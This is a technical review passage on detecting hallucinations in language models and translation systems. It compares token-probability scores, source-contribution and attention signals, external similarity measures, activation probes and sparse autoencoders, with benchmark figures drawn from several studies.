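Wastl and colleagues found that self-consistency usually beat the GPT-4o mini prompt when the original model had more than 8 billion parameters, though they warn that the samples were small. This result also needs care because both methods did worse than marking everything in Chinese, where larger models wrote most of the answers. The overlap there was 0.45 for self-consistency, 0.42 for the prompt and 0.48 for marking everything.

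On a small validation set, the rank correlation with the soft labels was 0.31 for self-consistency and 0.32 for the cross-model version. Wastl and colleagues gave every marked span a probability of 1, however low its consistency, so these correlations do not measure whether a model's answers disagree more about the words that more annotators marked.

### Adding outside knowledge

The overlap rose from 0.41 to 0.47 when GPT-4o mini's answers replaced the original model's, with the same alignment method. GPT-4o mini's answers were presumably more accurate, so they served partly as a reference text. SelfCheckGPT improved similarly when Manakul and colleagues replaced its samples with a paragraph from Wikipedia.

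Some teams used outside knowledge directly. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) adds it to a modified SelfCheckGPT and reports an average overlap of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.57 with the soft labels. If these averages cover all 14 languages, the comparable overlap is 0.37 for the self-consistency method of Wastl and colleagues and 0.51 for their GPT-4o mini prompt. The comparison is rough because the teams used different models, but outside knowledge seems to improve greatly on a small model's own samples and only slightly on a stronger model that looks nothing up. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* also reports that adding knowledge was important, based on a small test that removed parts of the system.

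Another approach is to imitate the annotators. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used one model to propose hallucinated spans and three others to vote on them. Their system came first in Arabic and Basque. Voting suits this competition because the labels also come from annotators' votes. But several models, like several people, may all miss the same obscure error, and if the annotators missed it too, the score would not fall.

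### Which names in a biography are false

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer look at token probabilities. It uses 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which an earlier dataset, FActScore, had already split into short facts and labelled according to whether Wikipedia supported each one. GPT-4o matched these facts to words in the biographies. If a sentence gave the right birth date but the wrong birthplace, only the place counted as hallucinated. The researchers then checked all the labels by hand. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's labels and the checked labels was 0.94.

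The dataset has 18,785 labelled entities, of which 15% are hallucinated. An entity can be a full date, a phrase such as "acting career", a single word such as "is", or even a comma. The labels are yes-or-no and do not record severity.

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores, averaging each over the tokens of an entity:

- **Token probability**, as −log p for the token in the text.
- **Entropy** over all the tokens that could have come next.
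- **Claim-conditioned probability (CCP)**, which considers the ten likeliest alternatives to a token. It rises with the share of probability on alternatives that would contradict the text, and ignores those that neither contradict it nor mean the same.
- **SAR**, short for "shifting attention to relevance", which multiplies −log p by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when the token is removed.
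- **Focus**, which scores only keywords, such as names, nouns and numbers, and gives every other token 0.

Focus also makes an allowance for rare words, by raising their probabilities relative to those of common words. It then adds uncertainty from earlier in the text:

Focus score = token's own uncertainty + 0.9 × weighted average of earlier scores.

The weights come from the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. For example, uncertainty about a player's nationality can raise the score of a club that the model names later.

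The first version of the work, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), gives these results for Llama 3 8B:

| Score | AUC | AUC-PR (chance 0.15) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

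The precision and recall figures are for the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the two. The researchers chose this threshold using the same labels they tested it on, so the results would probably be worse on new text.

An average biography has about 120 entities, 18 of them hallucinated. At these thresholds, token probability would find 13 of the 18 but raise about 61 false alarms. Focus would find 12 and raise about 19 false alarms. CCP's best threshold flags every entity, so it would find all 18 but raise about 102 false alarms.

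Part of Focus's lead comes from ignoring words that are rarely false. Yeh and colleagues report how often each kind of word is hallucinated. Based on their figures, a rule that flags every noun, name and number, without measuring uncertainty, would have an AUC of roughly 0.62. This estimate counts words instead of entities, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that token probability located false entities no better than this simple rule.

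The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of model. Across 17 open models, the AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus and from 0.54 to 0.62 for token probability. Larger models were generally no better than smaller ones.

Yeh and colleagues used the 17 models as stand-ins for ChatGPT, which wrote the biographies, so the scores are not internal signals of the model that made the errors. To justify this, they had three open models write biographies and compared each model's token log-probabilities with those that other open models gave to the same text. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, which shows that open models give similar probabilities to the same text, but not that ChatGPT would do so too. In the SelfCheckGPT study, token probabilities from stand-in models did much worse than GPT-3's own, so ChatGPT's own probabilities might have located its errors better.

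### Correct words with low probabilities

Methods based on token probabilities often flag correct names because the sentence could have continued in several correct ways. One biography says the actress Taral Hicks appeared in "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly". The films could come in any order, so several titles are plausible after "appearing in films such as", and each has a fairly low probability. Focus flagged "A Bronx Tale" and even "American", although both are correct. Focus adjusts for rare words, but this does not solve the problem because the uncertainty comes from the number of possible continuations.

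Uncertainty is also highest at the start of a sentence, where hallucinations are less common. A sentence can begin in many ways, so models give low probabilities to its first few words and become more confident as it goes on. But only 9% of the first six words in a sentence are hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Token probability therefore raises more false alarms early in sentences and misses more errors towards the end. Focus misses fewer of these late errors because it carries uncertainty forward, but it also flags more correct words there.

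The two better scores, SAR and Focus, also miss some errors. SAR gives little weight to a word if removing it barely changes the meaning of the sentence. Removing either word alone from "Santa Cruz" makes little difference, so SAR can miss a false place name like this. Focus concentrates on names, nouns and numbers, so it often misses false verbs and adverbs.

All five scores did worst on the most accurate biographies. In the 54 biographies with fewer than 10% of entities hallucinated, even the best threshold gave an F1 of about 0.2. Yeh and colleagues suggest that future detectors should also use the model's internal states. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) does this with probes that score each token, although its labels come from an automatic pipeline instead of human marking.

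## Internal signals and graded severity in machine translation

The tests on HalluEntity used yes-or-no labels and other models' probabilities in place of ChatGPT's. Machine translation allows a cleaner test of whether internal signals track severity. Annotators can check a translation against the source sentence without looking up facts, and they can grade a hallucination by its extent. If the translation model is open, researchers can compute the signals from the same model that made the error.

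### Three internal signals

Sequence log-probability is the average token log-probability of a translation. With x for the source sentence and y_1 to y_m for the tokens,

sequence log-probability = (1/m) × Σ log p(y_k | y_1 … y_(k−1), x).

A score of −0.39 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.68, and −2.76 to one of 0.06. Lower scores are more suspicious.

Source contribution measures how much each output token depends on the source. A translation model generates each token from two inputs, the source sentence and the translation so far. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called ALTI to estimate how much each input contributes. ALTI breaks the output of each layer into a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and estimates each vector's share of the sum. The shares of the source tokens add up to the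 source contribution for one output token. The score for the translation is the average over its output tokens, so if the source contributed 70%, 60% and 20% to three tokens, the score would be 0.5. A low score suggests that the model was mostly continuing its own text.

Dale and colleagues give both scores for some English–Spanish translations in HalOmi:

| English source | Spanish translation | Hallucinated part | Sequence log-probability | Source contribution |
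|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence calling Newt Gingrich a former Speaker of the House | Calls it the "Cámara de Representantes" | "de Representantes" | −0.39 | 0.64 |
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | None | −2.76 | 0.69 |
| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | "amigo" | −2.58 | 0.58 |
| "Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" ("Why don't you do it?") | Everything | −2.18 | 0.37 |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | Everything | −2.40 | 0.23 |

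The correct translation of "Kemet", an ancient name for Egypt, has the lowest log-probability of the five, probably because it is short and the word is rare. Source contribution does better here, since its two lowest scores are for the two full hallucinations. Neither signal makes the Gingrich sentence look suspicious, but its extra words are true.

The third signal looks for anomalies in attention. Each time the model writes a token, its cross-attention spreads a total weight of 1 over the source tokens. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, averaged these weights over the whole translation to get each source token's share of the attention. They then calculated two distances:

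- **Distance from an even spread**, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. With four source tokens, shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give a distance of 0.1, while 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.6.
- **Distance from good translations.** This is how much attention would have to move, and how far along the sentence, to match the pattern in a good translation of similar length. The score averages the four closest matches.

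Their combined detector uses the first distance if it is extreme and the second otherwise.

Outside measures compare a translation with its source without using the translation model itself. LaBSE, trained to pick the true translation of a sentence from several candidates, turns both sentences into embeddings and measures their similarity. BLASER 2.0-QE also starts from embeddings but predicts how people would rate the similarity in meaning. XNLI multiplies the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source. All three depend on other models that must have learned both languages well.

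### Partial and full detachment in German–English

Early evidence came from one small German–English model. Another group, also led by Nuno Guerreiro, used ten detection methods to pick 3,415 suspicious translations out of 1.8 million. Professional annotators found 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors among them. A hallucination was fully detached if nothing in it had support in the source, strongly detached if a significant part had none, and oscillatory if it repeated words or phrases.

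Guerreiro and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Score | All hallucinations | Strongly detached | Fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Attention anomaly | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

On the same translations, Dale and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.85 for ALTI on all hallucinations and 0.99 on the fully detached ones. When they set each detector to catch 90% of the fully detached hallucinations, 67% of ALTI's flags were correct, compared with 31% for sequence log-probability. When they set each to catch 90% of all hallucinations, only 12.5% of ALTI's flags and 14% of log-probability's were correct. Random flagging would have achieved 9%.

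The internal signals identified the worst cases well but did not rank the rest by severity. Scores for strongly detached hallucinations fell into two clusters, one similar to the scores for full hallucinations and the other similar to those for ordinary errors. Ordinary errors scored much like correct translations. Of the detectors, only LaBSE gave scores that clearly separated full hallucinations, partial hallucinations and everything else, in that order.

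### Hallucinations provoked by small changes to the source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) questioned whether low source contribution marks a hallucination in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They altered English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising some words or inserting a token at the start, and kept as hallucinations the Chinese translations that changed completely. They measured contributions with a different method from ALTI and found that the source contributed slightly more to these hallucinations than to the original translations.

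Two other patterns did mark the hallucinations. The model relied on a small number of source tokens, especially near the start of the sentence, and kept relying on the same ones as it wrote. In an ordinary translation, the model's focus shifts across the source. Xu and colleagues measured this "staticity" as the similarity between the source contributions in successive stretches of the output, which is 1 if the proportions never change.

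They trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on the provoked hallucinations, using staticity and the contributions of the first and last source tokens. They then tested it on translations of unaltered text. Human annotators had labelled some of these translations as detached hallucinations.

| Score | AUC, German–English | AUC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using source contributions | 0.91 | 0.97 |
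| The same without staticity | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The same features, calculated from attention | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| The translation model's probability score | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The probability score did no better than guessing, whereas sequence log-probability had reached 0.83 on the other German–English dataset. The type of text may explain part of the difference, because these sentences came from EU legislation and TED talks, which were unlike most of the models' training data. Xu and colleagues observed low probabilities for faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities for hallucinations made of common words.

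The annotators chose among five labels, but the test counted only detached hallucinations as positive. It counted a translation with a few unfaithful phrases as negative, so it cannot show whether the classifier's scores rise with severity.

### A score for ordering severity

To use all four of HalOmi's grades (none, word-level, partial and full), Dale and colleagues score a detector by

severity-ordering score = 1 − (wrongly ordered pairs / all pairs with different grades).

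Suppose two translations are sound and three others have a word-level, a partial and a full hallucination, respectively. Of the ten pairs, nine differ in grade. If a detector rates one sound translation as more suspicious than the word-level and partial hallucinations but orders the other pairs correctly, it scores 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. With only two grades, the score equals AUC.

In practice, the share of differently graded pairs that a detector ranks correctly stays close to AUC even with four grades, because most of those pairs include a translation with no hallucination. In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) counted 148 English–Russian translations in HalOmi: 141 with no hallucination, one with a word-level hallucination, two with partial ones and four with full ones. Only 14 of the 1,001 pairs with different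 grades compare two hallucinations, so a detector could get all 14 wrong and still score 0.986 if it ranked the rest correctly.

The problem is smaller where hallucinations are more common. If a third of the translations were hallucinated and the three levels were equally frequent, one pair in seven would compare two hallucinations. Even then, a high score would mainly show that a detector separates hallucinations from sound translations. Scoring hallucinations alone would test severity more directly, but the English–Russian set has too few hallucinations to do this.

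### Results in 18 translation directions

*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists HalOmi scores for every translation direction. Ten are between English and a high-resource language (one with plenty of training text), such as German or Arabic. Six are between English and the low-resource languages Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, which the model's training data paired with English but not with each other.

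| Score | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish–Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Source contribution (ALTI) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Attention anomaly | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The best detectors reached about 0.89 in high-resource directions and 0.79 in low-resource ones. Huang and colleagues later used OTTAWA, an external measure based on translated words that have no counterpart in the source. It reached 0.91 in high-resource directions but only 0.67 in low-resource ones.

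Sequence log-probability was the most consistent internal signal. Its scores for individual translation directions ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, while ALTI's ranged from 0.36 to 0.97. ALTI scored lowest on English–Russian, which had only seven hallucinations, each accounting for about 14% of the comparisons. A few unusual translations could therefore have caused the low score, so the averages are more reliable than the scores for individual directions.

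In low-resource directions, log-probability and ALTI did better than most outside measures. LaBSE fell from 0.89 to 0.66 and XNLI dropped close to chance, probably because the models behind them had been trained on too little text in these languages. BLASER, also an outside measure, had the highest low-resource average, so internal signals are not always the best choice for these languages.

ALTI's average fell from 0.78 to 0.71, less than log-probability's, which fell from 0.88 to 0.70. One possible reason is that low-resource hallucinations more often involve ignoring the source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that in M2M, another family of translation models, detached hallucinations were more frequent in low-resource languages and oscillatory ones were less frequent.

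The ranking of the two signals reverses when the task is to find the hallucinated words, with ALTI outperforming token log-probability. In the word-level test reported by Huang and colleagues, ALTI's AUC was 0.87 in high-resource translation directions and 0.69 in low-resource ones, compared with 0.73 and 0.66 for token log-probability. Probability tends to be low at the start of a sentence whether or not the words are wrong, as it does in biographies written by ChatGPT.

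A variant of token probability compares the model's prediction with and without the source:

contrastive score = log p(token | source, earlier tokens) − log p(token | earlier tokens).

If a word is about as likely without the source as with it, the model may have generated it from learned language patterns rather than from the source. Dale and colleagues found this comparison more informative than ordinary log-probability for high-resource languages. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) applies the same idea to sign language by comparing each word's probability with and without the source video.

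Signals can also complement each other. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) puts the scores of several detectors on a common scale and combines them. On HalOmi's high-resource directions, combining log-probability, ALTI and attention anomaly gave an AUC of 0.90, slightly above the 0.89 for LaBSE alone. On the older German–English dataset, the same combination reached 0.89, below LaBSE's 0.92. The paper's HalOmi sample probably included translations from a deliberately disrupted model, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

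Disrupting a model can change which signal looks best. Dale and colleagues weakened the connection between the source and the output to provoke more hallucinations. ALTI's average score was 0.74 on natural translations and 0.83 on those from the weakened model, while log-probability's fell from 0.79 to 0.72. The intervention probably favours ALTI, because it reduces the model's use of the source, which is what ALTI measures. Results from provoked hallucinations, including those of Xu and colleagues, therefore need checking on natural ones.

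### Why attention anomaly failed

Attention anomaly had an AUC of 0.87 on the first German–English dataset but averaged 0.53 across HalOmi's 18 directions. It scored only 0.65 on HalOmi's German–English translations, so the additional languages cannot explain the whole drop. Dale and colleagues' version came within about 0.02 of the original result on the original data, so a coding error is also unlikely.

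The translation model is a more likely cause. In NLLB-200, the model behind HalOmi, most attention heads put about 75% of their weight on the marker that ends the source sentence, so attention is very uneven even for good translations. The vector for this marker is also about ten times smaller than those for other tokens, so even a large weight on it passes on little information. Unlike raw attention, ALTI takes vector size into account.

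Leaving the marker out helped only a little. The score for distance from an even spread rose from 0.49 to 0.55, while the combined detector's score fell from 0.53 to 0.52. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that vector size matters. It found that tokens attracting a disproportionate share of attention gave the strongest signals of hallucination when the vectors they passed on were also large.

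### Sentences chosen with the detectors under test

The way HalOmi's sentences were chosen could also have affected the scores. Dale and colleagues picked only 747 of the 2,865 translations (26%) uniformly at random. They drew another 1,125 (39%) at random but gave suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, and the remaining 993 (35%) were those with the worst detector scores. They used log-probability, ALTI, LaBSE and XNLI to select sentences, then tested these detectors on the same sentences. Attention anomaly and BLASER were also tested but were not used for selection.

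When a detector is used in this kind of selection, the sample includes too few of the hallucinations it would miss, which raises its score, and too many of the sound translations it wrongly flags, which lowers it.

A detector's measured AUC can fall more if the detector isn't used to choose which translations are annotated. Suppose 10 of 1,000 translations are hallucinated. Detector A ranks five of the hallucinations among its 50 most suspicious translations, and detector B ranks the other five among its 50. Both rank everything else at random, so both have an AUC of about 0.73. If researchers annotate A's 50 most suspicious translations and a random 50 of the others, A's expected AUC is about 0.74, but B's falls to about 0.50 because the sample is missing nearly all the hallucinations that only B could find.

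Attention anomaly was not used to select HalOmi's translations, so the dataset may understate how well it works. The first German–English dataset may have had the opposite bias, because the methods used to select its translations appear to have included an older attention-based rule. BLASER performed best on HalOmi even though it was not used in the selection either. However, it compares embeddings, as LaBSE and LASER do, and both of those were used. They may have brought in the kinds of hallucination that BLASER also detects.

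HalOmi records how each sentence was chosen, so researchers could recalculate the scores on the random sample alone. For high-resource languages, this would leave about 40 translations per direction, most of them without hallucinations. A larger random sample would give a fairer comparison but would require far more annotation.

### Other translation models

HalOmi covers only the smallest version of NLLB-200, which has 600 million parameters. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, compared this model with seven other systems on 1,485 Sinhala sentences. They trained a detector to flag hallucinated tokens in English translations and used it in place of human raters. They calculated the rank correlation between each system's log-probability and the share of flagged tokens.

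The correlation was −0.10 for the NLLB model and −0.44 for a version of mT5, a weaker system. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke conclude that the errors that remain in strong systems are largely ones the model is confident about. But part of the difference arises because flags were rare. The detector flagged something in 51 of NLLB's translations and 329 of mT5's, so most translations tie at zero. Even perfect agreement would give correlations of only about −0.32 for NLLB and −0.73 for mT5. Relative to these limits, the link is still weaker for NLLB, but the gap is smaller than in the raw correlations.

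Two other features of the study make its correlations hard to interpret. It summed the token log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so longer translations tend to look more suspicious. The detector was trained on English sentences altered by a program, and nobody checked its flags on the real translations.

Large language models are now also used for translation, and they may make different errors. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reported this finding after comparing M2M with GPT models, and the trade publication Slator highlights it in *Machine Translation Hallucination*. More recent work on large language models has often relied on measures external to the model. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER to find hallucinated translations and then trains the model to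 avoid them. It treats a translation as hallucinated if its score passes a threshold, so it does not test whether the model's own signals rise with severity.

Other studies use language models as judges. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) asks open models which of two translations contains a hallucination. Benkirane and colleagues had eight language models judge HalOmi's translations. The best models clearly beat BLASER for high-resource languages but performed about as well as it did for low-resource ones. For their main test, they merged the severity levels into a yes-or-no label because each level had so few hallucinations. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) keeps the four severity levels and instructs a language model to grade by them.

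HalOmi's results for internal signals may not hold for large language models. Sequence log-probability can be computed the same way, but attention anomaly would need a new definition because most of these models process the source and the translation as one text, without separate cross-attention. A comparable test would also need translations from an open language model, graded for severity by humans, with enough partial and full hallucinations to compare the two.

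## Predicting hallucination from a model's activations

Researchers designed the formulas for source contribution and attention anomaly by hand, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples which activations accompany hallucinations. Probes often reach AUCs above 0.9 on yes-or-no labels, though many of those tests are easier than real use. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to predicting severity, because its regression predicts a score from 0 to 1 for each summary. But an automatic judge gave those scores, and no human rated how severe the hallucinations were.

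### How researchers train and test a probe

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. Researchers choose a layer and a position, such as the last token of the answer, and record the list for many labelled answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the usual form of a linear probe. With h for the activations and w for the weights,

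P(hallucination) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training had produced weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the probe gives a 65% probability of hallucination. To predict a graded score, researchers can drop σ and fit an ordinary regression.

With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new answers. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on answers held out of training. They should also choose the layer without using the test answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, chose layers using only the training data. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reported the layer that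 did best on about 80 test answers, which probably made the results look slightly too good.

The position at which a probe reads the activations limits what it can detect. A probe that reads them before the model starts to answer can estimate only how likely the model is to get that question wrong, so it would give the same score to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question.

Probes can also be small neural networks with several layers, but their results are harder to interpret. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a multilayer probe may compute the answer itself, whereas a linear probe can use only what the activations already encode in a simple form. The extra layers also may not help much, since in Aiersilan's tests they never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01.

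### SAPLMA, EigenScore and semantic entropy probes

SAPLMA, from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), was an influential early probe. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they had two open models, OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B, read true and false statements on six topics, then trained a small network on the activations from each of five layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth to check that it had learned more than the facts of a particular topic. The models only read these statements, so the experiment did not test whether SAPLMA could detect a model's own hallucinations.

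*INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, which needs no labels. The model answers the same question several times, and the score measures how widely the activations for those answers spread out. Aiersilan's version of the formula is

EigenScore = log det((1/D) × X Xᵀ + αI).

Each row of X holds the activations for one answer, minus the average over all answers. D is the number of activations per answer, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant, here 0.001, that keeps the logarithm finite. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure the spread in different directions.

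If three answers have identical activations, X is zero and all three eigenvalues are 0.001, so the score is 3 × ln 0.001, or −20.7. If one answer differs from the other two and adds 0.5 to one eigenvalue, the score rises to −14.5. If all three differ and two eigenvalues rise by 0.5, it reaches −8.3. EigenScore therefore measures inconsistency between answers using activations instead of words, and it stays low when a model repeats a false answer.

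*INSIDE* argues that activations hold information about meaning that words and token probabilities lose, but EigenScore still requires several answers to each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this by training a linear probe to predict whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. Researchers sample repeated answers only to make the training labels. The trained probe needs a single pass through the model and can work before the model starts to answer. Unlike SAPLMA, it needs no outside facts for training. However, like semantic entropy itself, it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

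### Right and wrong answers from a dataset

Many recent tests record a model's activations as it reads a right answer and a wrong answer from a dataset. In this set-up, Aiersilan's linear probes had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on four datasets with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.95 with similar models on three datasets.

EigenScore reached only 0.43 to 0.53 in Aiersilan's tests, but the comparison was unfair. EigenScore samples new answers from the question alone, so its score does not depend on which of the two supplied answers the model is reading. Aiersilan acknowledges that the result reflects the test rather than the method's merits.

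Probes might also do well here by picking up differences in wording. Lee and colleagues ruled out the simplest difference, answer length, which alone had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.61, but others may remain. On HaluEval, a dataset of correct answers paired with invented ones, Aiersilan found that the spread of attention in the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94.

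Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors to find out how much of their success came from the design of the datasets. These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT, a probe on changes between layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the variance of activations over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
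| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Similarity to the reference text | 0.98 | 0.69 | not available | 0.77 |

The method in the last row uses only the wording of the answers, yet it reached 0.98 on HaluEval. In the HaluEval and TruthfulQA tests, the prompt contained both the correct answer and a false one, so a probe could also have relied on differences in wording. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions instead, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

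Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat RAGTruth and HaluBench as more realistic because the answers come from models writing freely. Human experts labelled the RAGTruth answers, and neither SAPLMA nor DRIFT did better than guessing on them. They say no method scored above 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table gives 0.78 for the probe on variance. That probe scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance. They attribute this to models repeating popular myths confidently, so that the activations for those false answers vary little.

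Results for the same kind of probe also differ widely between studies. SAPLMA had an AUC of 0.54 on HaluEval, while Aiersilan's version of it had an AUC of about 0.998. The studies used different models and text layouts, so a high AUC in one set-up is weak evidence of a high AUC in another.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A probe's weights are hard to interpret because each activation can contribute to many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as a topic or a writing style. With x for the activations,

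x ≈ b + Σ f_i × d_i.

Each d_i is the fixed direction of one feature, f_i is how strongly the feature is active on this token, and b is a constant. The strengths can't be negative. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few of them.

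For example, suppose a layer has two activations, with values of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reproduce the activations exactly by using the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, or the third alone with a strength of 5. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature. Real autoencoders have many more features than the layer has activations, which gives them enough directions to describe most tokens with only a few features.

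To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. They can also set its strength to zero while the model is writing and see what changes.

### Predicting a hallucination score from the article

Suresh and colleagues asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small open model from Google, to summarise 1,006 articles using only the information in them. An automatic judge, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary against its article from 0 (no hallucination) to 1 (maximum hallucination).

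They predicted this score from the article alone, before Gemma had written any of the summary:

1. Gemma reads the article, and a sparse autoencoder converts the activations from one layer into 16,384 features.
2. For each feature, they take its highest strength on any token in the article.
3. A method called partial least squares condenses these values into four weighted sums that vary with the hallucination score, then predicts the score from the four sums.

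They tested five layers with ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the regression on nine tenths of the articles and testing it on the rest, ten times over. Layer 11 gave the best results, with an R² of 0.271. Layer 18, the deepest of the five, did no better than chance. The regression also correctly classified summaries as scoring above or below the median 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

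An R² of 0.271, or a correlation of about 0.52, leaves nearly three quarters of the variance in the scores unexplained. The typical prediction error is only about 15% smaller than it would be from guessing the average score for every summary. The predictions might help someone decide which summaries to check first, but they are too imprecise to grade a single summary.

The regression also cannot distinguish two summaries of the same article. It predicts which articles Gemma tends to summarise badly, possibly from something as simple as length. A long article gives each feature more chances to reach a high strength, so feature values probably rise with length, and long articles may also be harder to summarise. Suresh and colleagues do not report how well length or topic alone would predict the score.

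### What the automatic scores measure

Some examples from Suresh and colleagues suggest that the judge's scores could differ considerably from human severity ratings. One summary, of a review of care for older people in Wales, gave an invented completion date and called the review the first of its kind. The summary's score later fell by 0.95, so it must have started at 0.95 or higher. A person rating likely harm might well consider these errors minor.

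Another summary said only that a boy's story was a reminder to stay positive in adversity. Suresh and colleagues criticize it for being too vague and leaving out his illness. They list no invented facts in it, yet it must have scored at least 0.74.

It is therefore unclear how well the features would predict human ratings. Even if HHEM-2.1 had a correlation of 0.8 with human severity ratings, the correlation between the regression's predictions and those ratings could mathematically be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.93. It would be about 0.42 if HHEM-2.1's errors were unrelated to the features. People would have to rate the summaries to find the true value.

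On other datasets, the same approach predicted yes-or-no labels assigned by automatic scoring, with mixed results. At layer 11, it had an AUC of 0.71 on TriviaQA, slightly above the 0.69 for the similarity of sampled answers, but the difference is smaller than the variation between test folds. On CoQA, where answers depend on a supplied text, as summaries do, it reached only 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the similarity score.

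### Suppressing ten features

Suresh and colleagues then tested whether the features help cause hallucinations. They picked the ten that mattered most to the layer 11 regression and set them to zero while Gemma wrote new summaries. They report that the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 for the 252 articles whose original summaries had the highest scores.

Part of this fall could have happened without any real improvement. A summary's score depends partly on how difficult the article is and partly on chance details of the wording. The worst quarter will include many summaries whose wording happened to raise their scores, so a new set of summaries for the same articles should score lower on average.

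Gemma wrote at temperature 0, so running it again would have produced the same summaries and scores. But suppressing features changes the wording, and suppressing ten irrelevant features could do so too. Suppose the average score for all the articles was 0.45, and the scores of two differently worded summaries of the same article had a correlation of 0.59. Any change that merely gave the worst quarter of summaries new wording would then lower their average from 0.91 to 0.72, which is the whole reported effect. Neither number is known, but both are plausible.

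Suppressing ten random features of similar strength would help settle the matter, as would reporting what happened to the other 754 articles. The appendix includes neither control. If the average score of those other articles rose by just 0.06, it would cancel out the improvement in the worst quarter. The ten features suppressed in the experiment also came from a regression on the same articles, so the intervention needs to be tested on new ones.

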